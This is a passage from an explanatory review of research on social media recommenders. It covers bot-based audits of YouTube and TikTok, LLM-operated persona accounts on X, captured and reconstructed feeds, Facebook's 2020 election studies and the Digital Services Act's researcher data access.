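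The figures in the table are the constant terms of a regression that also includes how many centre, right and far-right videos the person watched in the first phase, so they are not averages over all viewers. If those counts enter the regression as the printed formula shows, 0.029 is the up-next gap for someone who had watched none of the three. Each centre video lowers that gap by about 0.001. For someone who had watched 50 centre videos, the formula gives about −0.02, which would put the up-next bot very slightly to the right of the person. The moderating effect is clear for far-right viewers, but the study's own plots show little difference for centrists.

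Several further checks gave similar results. The bots imitating far-left viewers also drifted towards the centre, and subscribing the bots for the heaviest far-right viewers to those viewers' three favourite channels made no difference. The researchers then examined whether YouTube might overreact when someone watches two to four far-right videos within their last six, since earlier work had found that such bursts predict more far-right viewing later. The gap between person and bot was generally wider after a burst. The people carried on watching far-right videos, while the bots that relied on recommendations did so less.

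### How quickly YouTube forgets

In another experiment, bots imitated 44 medium or heavy far-right viewers for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to the viewing history of a randomly chosen centrist. The forgetting time is the number of videos a bot must watch after the switch before its recommendations look like those of a moderate viewer with no far-right history.

In the sidebar, the forgetting time was about 30 videos, whether the far-right history was long or short. The homepage's average score also became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared 90 videos after the switch, and the decline was slower after a longer far-right history. This makes sense if the sidebar depends mostly on the current video and the homepage on the account's whole history, though the experiment cannot confirm how YouTube builds either one.

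Watching 30 videos doesn't take long for someone who wants to leave a filter bubble, but the bots switched completely and never went back. The study didn't test what happens when a person still clicks on an old favourite once a week, which gives YouTube a mixed signal.

### What the comparison leaves out

The bots show what happens to someone who always follows the recommender's suggestions, but not what a person would watch without a recommender.

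Suppose the sidebar lists 30 videos, five of them far-right with a score of 0.20 and the rest neutral with a score of 0. A person who always picks a far-right video averages 0.20, and a bot that picks at random averages 0.03. The study would attribute the whole gap of 0.17 to the person's preference. But without a sidebar, this person might have found only a third of those far-right videos and watched neutral ones the rest of the time, averaging 0.07. The recommender would then have tripled their partisan score by making far-right videos easier to find. If they would have found all of those videos anyway, it would have had no effect on their score, but the experiment would give the same result.

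The recommender also influences the control bot, which replays what a real person watched in 2021 and 2022, when YouTube was already suggesting videos to them. Haroon and colleagues cite a figure that over 70% of YouTube viewing comes from recommendations. The study therefore counts any effect the feedback loop had already had on a person's viewing as part of that person's preferences.

The dates also differ. The control bot replayed videos from a period that included the 2022 US midterm elections, while the rule-following bots chose from what YouTube offered when the bots ran in early 2023. If politics was less prominent by then, that alone would make the rule-following bots look more moderate.

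Every video from a channel gets the same score, so a recommender that picked the angriest videos from a mildly conservative channel would seem as moderate as one that picked the mildest. About 20% of the videos had no score. The main analysis drops them, but the results held up when the researchers filled in the missing scores. They point out that the panel covers only desktop computers and that the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The results apply only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content.

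Even so, the study found that YouTube's choices for far-right viewers were less extreme than the viewers' own. This is good evidence against the popular claim that passive viewers who let YouTube choose end up watching more extreme videos than they would have picked themselves. The result was partly to be expected, since a recommender has little room to offer anything more extreme to someone who already watches mostly far-right videos.

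Haroon and colleagues' results are more compatible with this finding than they first appear. They compared the slant of each account's history with that of its recommendations and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would mean the recommendations were as partisan as the history, and 0 would mean no relationship. The slope was 0.58 for the top homepage video and 0.36 for the first eight, so the recommendations leaned the same way as the history, but less strongly. Haroon and colleagues describe this pattern as congenial, while the other study, which uses a different baseline, describes it as moderating.

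The two studies disagree about what happens further along the recommendation trail. Haroon and colleagues found more very-right videos for very-right accounts, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no drift. One difference is that Haroon and colleagues score each video separately. Another is that their accounts had watched only political videos from a single category, which few people do.

Audits have also reached different conclusions about which political side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues saw signs of a right-wing bias, because accounts trained on an equal mix of very-left and very-right videos got mostly right-leaning recommendations. Another audit, which used 360 bots, is titled *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*.

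### Changing only what the platform can see

Some questions about recommenders do not require knowing what a person would otherwise have watched. One is whether a platform treats two accounts differently because of their stated age or location. Audits often get this wrong too, according to Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. If the "older" bot also behaves like an older person, a difference in the feeds could come from either the age or the behaviour. The quantity they want holds behaviour fixed:

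Δ = (average outcome when the platform sees signal s₁, with behaviour π) − (average outcome when it sees s₀, with the same behaviour π)

One study ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from election day in November 2024. A language model operated each account according to one of 14 personas built from census data and a survey of political types. For each post, the model decided whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. Each persona had 80 accounts, divided between a baseline group and three groups that each changed one visible detail of the account, either age, gender or location. The persona stayed the same, so only the visible detail could explain a systematic difference between the groups.

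Averaged over all personas, changing these details had almost no effect. Individual personas showed about twice as many significant effects as expected by chance, and the effects went in different directions. For example, changing the age might bring one type of user more toxic posts and another type fewer.

The study also compared X's ranked "For You" feed with the chronological "Following" feed. The ranked feed contained more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts, and showed right-leaning personas less left-leaning content. Morosini and colleagues argue that any bias in the language model cancels out when they compare accounts with the same persona. This holds for the age, gender and location tests, but not for the comparison of feeds, because the accounts could follow authors they came across while browsing. The ranked feed therefore influenced what later appeared in the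 chronological one, as in the Knight Institute's simulation.

European law forbids platforms to show minors advertisements based on profiling. *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (KInIT, 2026) describes an audit of TikTok in which researchers at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Slovakia set up accounts posing as minors and adults with the same interests. The formal advertisements that the minors' accounts received showed no sign of profiling, but influencers' promotions and undisclosed commercial videos closely followed the minors' interests. Auditors can check whether TikTok follows the rule without knowing what minors would have watched without TikTok.

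### Repeating the TikTok audits

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated two earlier studies of what makes TikTok personalise a feed, to find out how long audit findings last. The work took about nine person-months. One study's published code was incomplete, and the link to the other's did not work. TikTok had changed its page structure and now showed many more advertisements and livestreams. It banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards.

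The main findings also changed. In the earlier studies, following a creator had the strongest effect on the feed, and watching a video had about as much effect as liking one. In early 2025, watching had the strongest effect. The earlier studies also found that watching more than 75% of a video made little further difference, but Mosnar and colleagues found a strong effect when an account watched the same video four times.

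It is hard to know whether TikTok's algorithm had changed, because the methods were also flawed. In some of the earlier tests, the bots had watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than the others. The results also depended on how personalisation was measured. One common measure assumes that a feed becomes more personal as its videos become less popular. By that measure, liking videos or following creators at random personalised the feed strongly, but watching for longer did not. When the researchers compared the videos' hashtags instead, watching for longer had the strongest effect.

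The team then used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of the bots' activity. The viewing history matched almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions in the mobile app appeared normally. The bots had clicked "like" on the website, and the recommender may never have received those likes. If so, an audit that finds a weak effect of liking could be measuring a fault in the website.

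The feeds are also noisy. Bots that did exactly the same things had feeds with an average hashtag similarity of only 10%, compared with 35% in one of the earlier studies. An auditor using a handful of accounts can easily mistake such differences for personalisation.

### Predicting what the accounts should do

Mosnar and colleagues call for audits that researchers can repeat regularly, with bots that behave more like people. KInIT's AI-Auditology project, which ran from August 2024 to mid-2026, tried to build tools for such audits. *Model-based Algorithmic Auditing of Social Media AI Algorithms* (Srba, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea behind the project, model-based auditing, in which researchers maintain a simplified statistical model of a platform and its users and use it to design and run audits.

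The model in KInIT's *D2.1 Social media model and user interaction prediction methods* (2026) first draws an age group, gender and region for each simulated user from the platform's known population. It then works out how long such a user spends on the platform, which topics they prefer and how often they respond to videos. TikTok twice rejected the project's request for research data and later offered only a restricted version, so many of these figures come from marketing blogs.

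A separate program, the interaction predictor, decides what a bot does with each video:

1. It collects the title, description and author, and turns the soundtrack into text.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1 in the published audits, labels the video's topic and, where relevant, its stance (for example, for or against vaccination).
3. A rule turns the labels into an action. If the video matches the bot's assigned interest, the bot watches it to the end, likes it and bookmarks it. Otherwise it moves on after one or two seconds.

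Speed matters because many videos last only 10 to 15 seconds and TikTok may treat a few seconds of hesitation as a sign of interest. Using the soundtrack improved topic labels by about 2% on average and stance labels by 6%.

On a set of 350 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4.1 identified the topic correctly in 95% to 98% of cases and the stance in 90% to 100%, depending on the subject. These figures do not measure whether a person with that interest would have watched the video. In the example settings for KInIT's model of TikTok users, people aged 18 to 24 respond to 15% of what they see, whereas the bots like and bookmark every matching video.

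The project has also built a more flexible version, in which a language model receives a written description of a person and chooses the action. It has no memory yet, so it responds to the twentieth cooking video in a row as it did to the first. KInIT plans to add memory so that simulated users can get bored. For now, the team proposes checking whether the simulated user interacts with videos that match its description, which again tests how well the model follows instructions. *PersonaAct* (2026) describes agents that learn from video frames and sound, with personas based on interviews with real users. Its tests cover only two personas.

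The choice of rule can affect what an audit finds. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues' *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used the predictor to run 68 accounts. One group of 32 accounts started by watching 25 videos on a single subject: flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics. For the next 15 days they browsed the For You feed for up to an hour a day, and also watched, liked and bookmarked any cooking video that appeared.

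The eight accounts for each subject were shown 5,117 videos on US politics, 735 on flat-earth theory, 126 on vaccines and six on climate change. Cooking videos came to dominate the feeds for every subject except politics. Pecher and colleagues call this a neutralising effect, and think that popularity alone cannot explain it, because hashtags about vaccines are about as popular as those about US politics. But the bots' behaviour also signalled a strong interest in cooking to TikTok. An account interested in flat-earth theory that skipped the cooking videos might have been shown a very different feed in the second week. The audit also ran on TikTok's website, where likes may not affect recommendations.

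Four more accounts began by watching equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing political videos, then interacted with both kinds. Their feeds leaned clearly to the left in January 2026. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, had found the reverse. In 323 week-long runs between April and November 2024, accounts that began with Republican videos received about 11.5% more content matching their party than accounts that began with Democratic videos. The Democratic accounts saw more content from the other side, and most of it attacked Democrats. Attacks on Democrats made up 14.2% of the partisan videos in Democratic accounts' feeds, while attacks on Republicans made up 5.8% in Republican accounts' feeds.

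Ibrahim and colleagues also built 48 models of what a feed would contain if it depended only on visible measures of popularity, such as likes, comments and followers. The real skew towards Republicans was much larger than these models predicted. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the remaining skew came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else. They could classify only videos with an English transcript, about a quarter of all recommendations.

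TikTok's recommender may have changed between the two audits, or it may have favoured attacks on whoever was in power both times. Such a feed would have leaned right in 2024, when Democrats held the White House, and left in January 2026, when Republicans held it. Neither study tested the second explanation, but Pecher and colleagues do suggest that current events may have influenced their result, and that an audit would have to run for months to separate a lasting tendency from the effect of the news.

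## Records and reconstructions of real users' feeds

The bots in the last section record what a platform shows to automated accounts. Real people have years of history on a site and friends who post there, so their feeds may look different. Researchers have four main ways to find out what real feeds contain, and each leaves something out.

### Ways into someone else's feed

A browser extension is a small program that participants add to their web browser, where it can copy the posts a social network loads when they open it. The company does not have to agree to this, and the extension can copy two feeds for the same person at almost the same moment. But it does not work in phone apps, and the recommender may treat the app and the website differently, as Mosnar and colleagues' missing TikTok likes suggest. Unless the extension also tracks scrolling, it misses dwell time, or how long someone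 looks at a post. Platforms use this information. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's ranker predicted ten things, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

In data donation, people ask a platform for its records about them and give the records to researchers. The records can cover phones as well as computers, but they contain only what the company includes. Both methods also depend on volunteers, who may not be typical users.

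A company can also let outside researchers study its logs. The logs cover nearly every user on every device, but the company has a say in which questions are answered, and other researchers usually can't check the raw data.

The last option is to rebuild a feed from public data, by collecting the posts of the accounts a person follows and putting them in some order. Researchers can do this for any past date for which someone saved the posts. They cannot recover posts from accounts the person did not follow, and by 2023 such posts made up half of an average Twitter feed. *The Missing Link* cites figures that suggest a larger gap on Meta's services, with 17% of content on Facebook and 7% on Instagram coming from friends and followed accounts.

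### Two feeds for one person at one moment

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues used a browser extension to compare Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited American adults on a website for paid online tasks, accepting only people who said they followed at least 50 accounts and opened Twitter several times a week.

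The extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data service to get the ten latest posts from the accounts that person followed. The extension covered the page while it worked, so the data record what Twitter would have shown people, not what they viewed. On average, 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both feeds.

Participants then answered questions about every post, with the two feeds mixed together in random order. They said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it. If they considered a post political, they also rated its leaning and said whether it was hostile to the other side and how it changed their view of people on the left and right. People could take part once in each of four periods. The final data cover 1,730 sessions from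 806 people. The analysis averages each person's sessions so that everyone counts once.

The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one.

| Measure | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
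| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such posts (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts (political posts only) | −0.18 |

The standard deviation measures how much chronological feeds differ between people. For anger, switching a person to the ranked feed therefore made a difference nearly half as large as the typical gap between two people's chronological feeds.

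Posts that the reader did not consider political count as zero for partisanship and hostility. The higher scores could therefore mean that the ranked feed had more political posts, or that its political posts were more extreme. Political posts in the ranked feed expressed much more anger than those in the chronological feed (+0.75), which suggests that more extreme posts are at least part of the explanation.

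The comparison holds constant whom each person follows, which earlier studies of emotional posts often failed to do. Those studies found that angry posts get more responses, but this could be because people choose to follow angry accounts. Milli and colleagues also asked participants what they wanted to see. Someone might prefer the angriest posts from the accounts they follow but have no way to request only those, so a ranker that favoured such posts would give them what they want. The participants' answers count against this for politics, since they wanted the ranked feed's political posts less than the chronological feed's.

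The researchers also built a third feed from the ten posts that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want could therefore narrow a feed politically more than ranking by engagement does. The evidence is limited, because each session had only about 18 different posts to choose from, and Twitter's ranker had picked more than half of them. People might welcome polite posts from the other side if any were available.

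The study has other limits, some of which Milli and colleagues discuss themselves:

- The ranked feed could include accounts the person did not follow, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reordering from the effect of adding strangers' posts.
- Participants rated every post, while real users scroll past many.
- The sample was younger than Twitter's users in a 2020 national survey (53% aged 18 to 34, against 33%) and more Democratic (56% against 43%).
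- A chronological feed also carries the ranker's influence, as in the Knight Institute's simulation, and authors may have learned to write the kind of post that the ranker favours.

According to the 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues, people agreed to take part 2,504 times, but the extension collected data in only 2,065 of those cases. In the rest, the person decided not to use the extension or it failed. The study lost another 335 sessions because the participant did not finish the survey or did not pass its attention checks.

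Another study of the same period, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), examined which tweets the ranker promoted among those published between 14 January and 7 February 2023. Tweets without likes had an amplification of −88%, where zero would mean that the ranking made no difference. Amplification rose with the share of people who liked a tweet, but only up to a point. The figure for tweets without likes is hard to interpret because low amplification may be a cause of the missing likes as well as a result, since a tweet that the ranker shows to few people has few chances to be liked.

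### Stated values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares what people say they value in general with the values that X's ranking favours, whereas Milli and colleagues asked people about individual posts. In September and October 2024, 715 active American users of X installed an extension that collected their ranked "For You" feed and their "Following" feed. The researchers set quotas for ethnicity, gender and party to make the group resemble the country.

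The study uses Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. Participants reported how much each value mattered to them. A language model trained on posts that people had labelled identified the values expressed by each post in participants' feeds. The researchers then estimated what they call amplification, which is whether posts expressing a certain value were more likely than others to get from the accounts a person follows into that person's ranked feed.

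X amplified posts about tradition, security and following rules most strongly (a coefficient of 0.133 for the group), and posts about openness to change much less (0.034). It demoted posts about personal success and power (−0.036) and those about caring for other people and nature (−0.054).

To see whose values the ranker was boosting, Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists. Suppose someone values caring most, then security, then tradition. The correlation is 1 if the ranker also boosts caring most, then security, then tradition, −1 if it boosts them in the reverse order, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They calculated this over all 19 values for each participant and averaged the results.

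People tend to follow accounts that share their values. The correlation between a person's values and the posts from accounts they follow was 0.302, while the correlation between their values and amplification was −0.150. The table shows these results by party and gives the same measure for the posts people responded to in the 24 hours after feed collection.

| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
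|---|---|---|
| Amplification by X | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Amplification by X (replication) | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| Posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The negative figures describe how the ranking changes the mix of posts, not the finished feed. If the accounts a person follows post mainly about caring and X's ranking slightly reduces the share of those posts, the feed may still be mainly about caring. For a single person, a correlation of −0.2 over 19 values is too weak to distinguish from chance. The average over hundreds of people is more reliable, and the party gap appeared in both the main study and the replication. It remains unclear whether the ranking slightly favors or disfavors Republicans' values, because the sign changed between the two studies.

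Epstein and colleagues think that replies may explain the gap. X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. People like and repost things that match their values, but they also reply to things that annoy them. A Democrat who argues with a post about tradition may therefore get more posts about tradition and argue with those too. The university's press article, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* in Stanford Report, makes the broader claim that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Only the figures for replies give that claim any support, and those for likes and reposts point the other way.

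The evidence about replies is thin. The data include 961 likes, reposts and replies with value labels, from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. If that share applies to these 961 events, the reply figures for both parties together depend on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs an experimental test.

The party gap may also have a simpler explanation. The study seems to compare every participant with one list of amplified values, estimated from everybody's feeds together. If so, the gap could appear even if X treats both parties the same. For example, if X boosts posts about tradition for everyone, and Republicans care more about tradition, the ranking will fit Republicans better. Epstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in the total likes, reposts and replies that posts received across the platform, which matched Republicans' values better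 than Democrats'. A ranker that learns from those totals could produce the gap without any feedback loop between a person and their own feed.

The amplification figures apply only to posts from followed accounts, because there is no list of all the posts from other accounts that X could have picked. They also describe the autumn before the 2024 election, more than a year before X published the code for its newer ranker.

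### Rebuilding feeds from follows and old posts

Extensions can't record past feeds, but researchers can roughly reconstruct them from saved posts and lists of followers. The simplest approach assumes that everyone sees the latest posts from the accounts they follow. *Distinguishing between Personal Preferences and Social Influence in Online Activity Feeds* (2016) does this for four websites to estimate how often people copy their friends. It assumes that feeds are chronological and that users pay attention only to the latest M actions by their friends.

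The choice of M affects the result. If users look at 20 actions but the researcher assumes ten, a user who copied the 15th will appear to have found the item alone, and the method will count the copying as personal taste. The paper warns that the assumption suits Facebook badly because Facebook's ranking is opaque. In such cases, it recommends recording what users were shown or using what is known about the algorithm to approximate the feed.

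A recent model replaces the chronological rule with a formula that leaves room for a recommender. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) follows the posts of a set of prominent accounts, which it calls leaders. The chance that a post on a user's screen comes from leader l is:

P(post is from l) = (A_l^γ × ω_l) ÷ (sum of A^γ × ω over all leaders)

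A is the number of posts a leader published in the period, γ sets how strongly the platform rewards frequent posting, and ω is how strongly the recommender favours showing that leader to that user. Suppose one leader posts 30 times and another 10 times. With γ = 1 and equal ω, the first leader gets 75% of the user's views of the two and the second gets 25%. Raising γ to 2 changes the split to 90% and 10%. If γ stays at 1 but ω is three times as high for the second leader, each gets 50%.

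The formula separates exposure from what the user does next, as the user models described earlier require. But ω is not in any public record, and researchers can't infer it from retweets alone, just as the propensity could not be inferred from the 18 clicks. They therefore need either some record of real feeds or an assumption about ω or the user's tastes.

Other researchers compare several possible rankings instead of estimating the real one. Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman (2024), in *Impacts of Personalization on Social Network Exposure*, took archived posts from X, fixed each user's inventory, and ordered it separately by recency, by popularity, by predicted engagement and at random. Any difference between the resulting feeds must come from the order, because the posts are the same.

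Exposure bias is the difference between how common a trait looks in a user's feed and how common it really is. Suppose 5% of people on a network hold a certain opinion, and those people have many followers. Someone who follows ten accounts may well follow two of them, so if everyone posts equally often, the opinion will seem to have 20% support even before any ranking. If a ranker then puts both accounts' posts in the first five and the user stops reading there, the opinion will seem to have 40% support. A user who reads all ten posts will see 20% support regardless of the order.

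Bartley and colleagues found that exposure bias depends most on how strongly a trait correlates with having many followers and on how long a session lasts. Simpler algorithmic feeds caused significantly more of this bias than chronological, popularity-sorted or deep-learning feeds.

The same team's *Bias Reduction in Social Networks through Agent-Based Simulations* (2024) gives a less favourable picture of deep learning. This study also simulates the posts and likes, on a network of about 173,000 users based on real Twitter followers from 2014. The researchers followed the feeds of 5,599 of these users over 36 simulated hours. Each user had a 20% chance of liking a post by someone with the same trait and a 5% chance otherwise. Two neural recommenders made the trait look rarer than it was and concentrated their recommendations on fewer accounts. Random order and a ranking that the team designed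 to reduce the bias came closest to showing how common the trait really was.

A likely reason is that people without the trait were in the majority in most runs and preferred posts from people like themselves. The recommenders learned from their likes and showed everyone more posts from the majority. The team also assigned the trait at random, so people with it did not have unusually many followers, as they might in real life. The two studies therefore start from different amounts of bias, and neither shows which of these orderings is closest to the feeds Twitter delivered.

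### Political news on Facebook

Only a platform can compare inventory, exposure and interactions for a whole country. Facebook did so with outside researchers for the 2020 US election. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used aggregated data on 208 million American users to compare three audiences for political news: people who could have seen an item because it was in their inventory, people who had it in their feed, and people who responded to it.

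The Facebook data run from 1 September 2020 to 1 February 2021, according to Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*. They include only political posts with a link that people had shared more than 100 times, so they leave out political statements, pictures and videos without a link. Facebook's software estimated each user's ideology.

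The study scores segregation from zero, when liberals and conservatives see the same news, to a maximum, when they see entirely different news. González-Bailón and colleagues report that segregation was high among people who could have seen the news, higher among those who did see it, and highest among those who responded to it. A large part of the news had an almost exclusively conservative audience, and no comparable part had an almost exclusively liberal one. Of the links that Facebook's fact-checking partners had rated as misinformation, 97% had mainly conservative audiences. News from Pages and groups was much more segregated than news from friends. David Lazer, one of the study's leaders, thinks this is because people stay friends with those they disagree with but join groups that suit them.

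Solomon Messing, in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), disputes that the rise in segregation from the potential audience to the actual one, after Facebook's ranking, shows a filter bubble. He points out that segregation rose only when the researchers counted whole websites, such as youtube.com. When they counted individual links, it was about the same before and after ranking. Messing is a former Facebook researcher who co-wrote *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, a 2015 study that made a similar comparison for 10.1 million users.

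An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose conservatives' inventory is half Fox News and half conservative YouTube videos, while liberals' is half MSNBC and half liberal YouTube videos. The segregation index is the average conservative share of the audience for what conservatives see, minus the same average for what liberals see. No link reaches both groups, so the index for links is 1, its maximum. But when the researchers count websites, YouTube has a mixed audience that is 50% conservative:

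- conservatives' average: 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%
- liberals' average: 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 50% = 25%
- index: 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5

Suppose the ranking favours news sites and cuts YouTube's share of both feeds to a quarter. The averages become 87.5% and 12.5%, and the index for websites rises to 0.75, while the index for links stays at 1. Neither feed has become more or less one-sided, but the higher website index makes it look as if a bubble has formed.

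Messing suggests that something like this may have occurred, perhaps because Facebook's ranker places Facebook's own videos above YouTube's. He also quotes González-Bailón and colleagues' warning that counting websites probably understates segregation, so the figures for links seem the better guide. After ranking, those figures rise slightly for links from friends and Pages and fall for links from groups, and these changes cancel out on average.

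There is good evidence that political news on Facebook was highly segregated in 2020, but only weak evidence that the ranking added to the segregation. Facebook's other recommenders could still have contributed, because they suggest friends, Pages and groups to users and so influence the inventory. A comparison that starts from the inventory does not measure the effect of those suggestions. Messing says critics rightly made the same objection to the 2015 study, which had put more weight on people's choices than on the algorithm.

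### Why studies of echo chambers disagree

An echo chamber is a group of people who mostly hear their own views repeated, whether or not a recommender is responsible. Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, reviewed 129 peer-reviewed studies published up to the end of 2023 and found that support for the idea of echo chambers depends a good deal on the method. Studies of homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect, and studies that use computational methods often support the idea, while studies of what people are exposed to across many media tend to contradict it.

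Someone who retweets only Democrats will look isolated in a network of retweets, but may still scroll past Republican posts every day without responding, and watch the evening news on television. Retweets record what the person chose to pass on, which is a small and unusually partisan part of what they saw.

Lazer gives a similar explanation for why the Facebook results surprised researchers. Most earlier work had examined which websites people visited directly and found fairly varied news diets. The Facebook study covered only widely shared political links on one platform, so it could find strong segregation even if the earlier studies were right about browsing.

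### What the law lets researchers see

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million users in the EU. Article 40 offers two routes, both for research on systemic risks in the EU (European Commission, 2025). Under paragraph 12, researchers apply to the company itself for data that is already publicly accessible on its platform. Under paragraph 4, they apply for non-public data, and a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator decides whether to approve the application.

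Jana Lasser, who studies recommenders at the University of Graz, notes in the European Research Council's *What users see* (2025) that public data do not include feeds. Researchers can request posts, replies and sometimes shares, but they cannot see what a platform showed each user. Even the public data have been hard to get. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German institute that studies the digital society, reports inconsistent application forms, delays by platforms and poor data in the first year.

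The route for non-public data could provide what Lasser is asking for, because the Weizenbaum Institute counts personalised recommendation histories among the data that the route covers. These would be impression logs for real users on all their devices, without recruiting volunteers. Most applications go to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because most of the largest platforms have their EU base in Ireland. According to its guide, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, researchers must first consider whether public data would be enough.

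Progress on giving researchers access to platform data under the Digital Services Act has been slow. Regulators planned to start approving researchers in October 2025, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*. In *If at first you don't succeed* (March 2026), Goanta and Iamnitchi described how their application had failed and what other applicants could learn from it. In May 2026, regulators and platforms were still meeting to get the first requests under way, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Regulators were then assessing applications, and platforms were cataloguing the data they hold, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable*.

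In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching the Act. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines the decision's consequences for researchers. A fine may make companies more willing to hand over data, but the user threshold still excludes smaller services, probably including academic networks such as ResearchGate.

A recommendation history would not show what users would have seen under a different recommender, so researchers would also need the inventory of items available to recommend, or a second feed like the one Milli and colleagues collected. Because platforms tightly control live experiments, Lasser's project is building simulated copies of social networks in which researchers can swap one recommender for another.

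## Experiments that change what people are shown

Captured feeds record what a recommender showed people, but they can't establish how it affected them. Someone who sees angry political posts every day and dislikes the other party may have learned the dislike from the feed, or the ranker may have picked the posts because the person already felt that way. Researchers can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to feeds. The groups then start with about the same mix of tastes and opinions, so a later difference between their averages must come from the feed or from chance. The control group provides an estimate of how the other group would have turned out if its feed had not been changed, which no log records.

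An experiment that changes what people are shown measures the effect of one feed compared with another, so the result depends on which comparison feed the researchers chose. That feed may be chronological, a reordered version of the platform's own ranking, or one the researchers slanted on purpose.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The collaboration between Meta and outside academics that measured the segregation of political news also ran experiments around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one that switched a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds for three months.

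People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Despite these changes, the researchers found no measurable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

The other experiment kept the ranking but changed whose posts it favoured. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 adult Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For the treated half, Facebook lowered the ranking of all posts, including non-political ones, from friends, Pages and groups that its software classed as sharing the user's politics. The table shows where the posts in treated and untreated users' feeds came from.

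| Source of posts | Control group | Treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing politics | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

More of the replacement posts came from politically mixed sources than from opposing ones. The average treated user saw 92 posts a day from like-minded sources, compared with 143 in the control group. Uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed, or by about one post a day.

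None of the eight attitudes the researchers chose in advance changed measurably, including affective polarisation (how much people dislike the other party compared with their own). The study was large enough to rule out effects above 0.12 standard deviations on all eight, and it could have detected an effect on affective polarisation as small as 0.019. The researchers reduced like-minded content but did not increase it, because they thought that would be unethical. They point out that an increase might have had a larger effect.

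Treated users saw fewer like-minded posts but were more likely to respond to each one they saw. The rate of comments and reshares on such posts rose by 0.13 standard deviations. The chance of a response given exposure, which the earlier examples called liking, therefore seems to depend on what else is in the feed, whereas inverse propensity weighting usually treats it as fixed for each user and item. Alternatively, the like-minded posts still shown after the demotion may have been only the most appealing ones, in which case users' tastes need not have changed.

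### Sixty-three changes to the control group

According to Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election, designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The control group's ranked feed in the Facebook experiments therefore changed partway through and was not the usual one. Guess and colleagues' paper did not report the changes.

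Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of news links and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after 3 November 2020. They argue that Facebook's emergency ranking changes could explain a considerable part of the 40.9% difference, and that readers may have wrongly concluded that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation.

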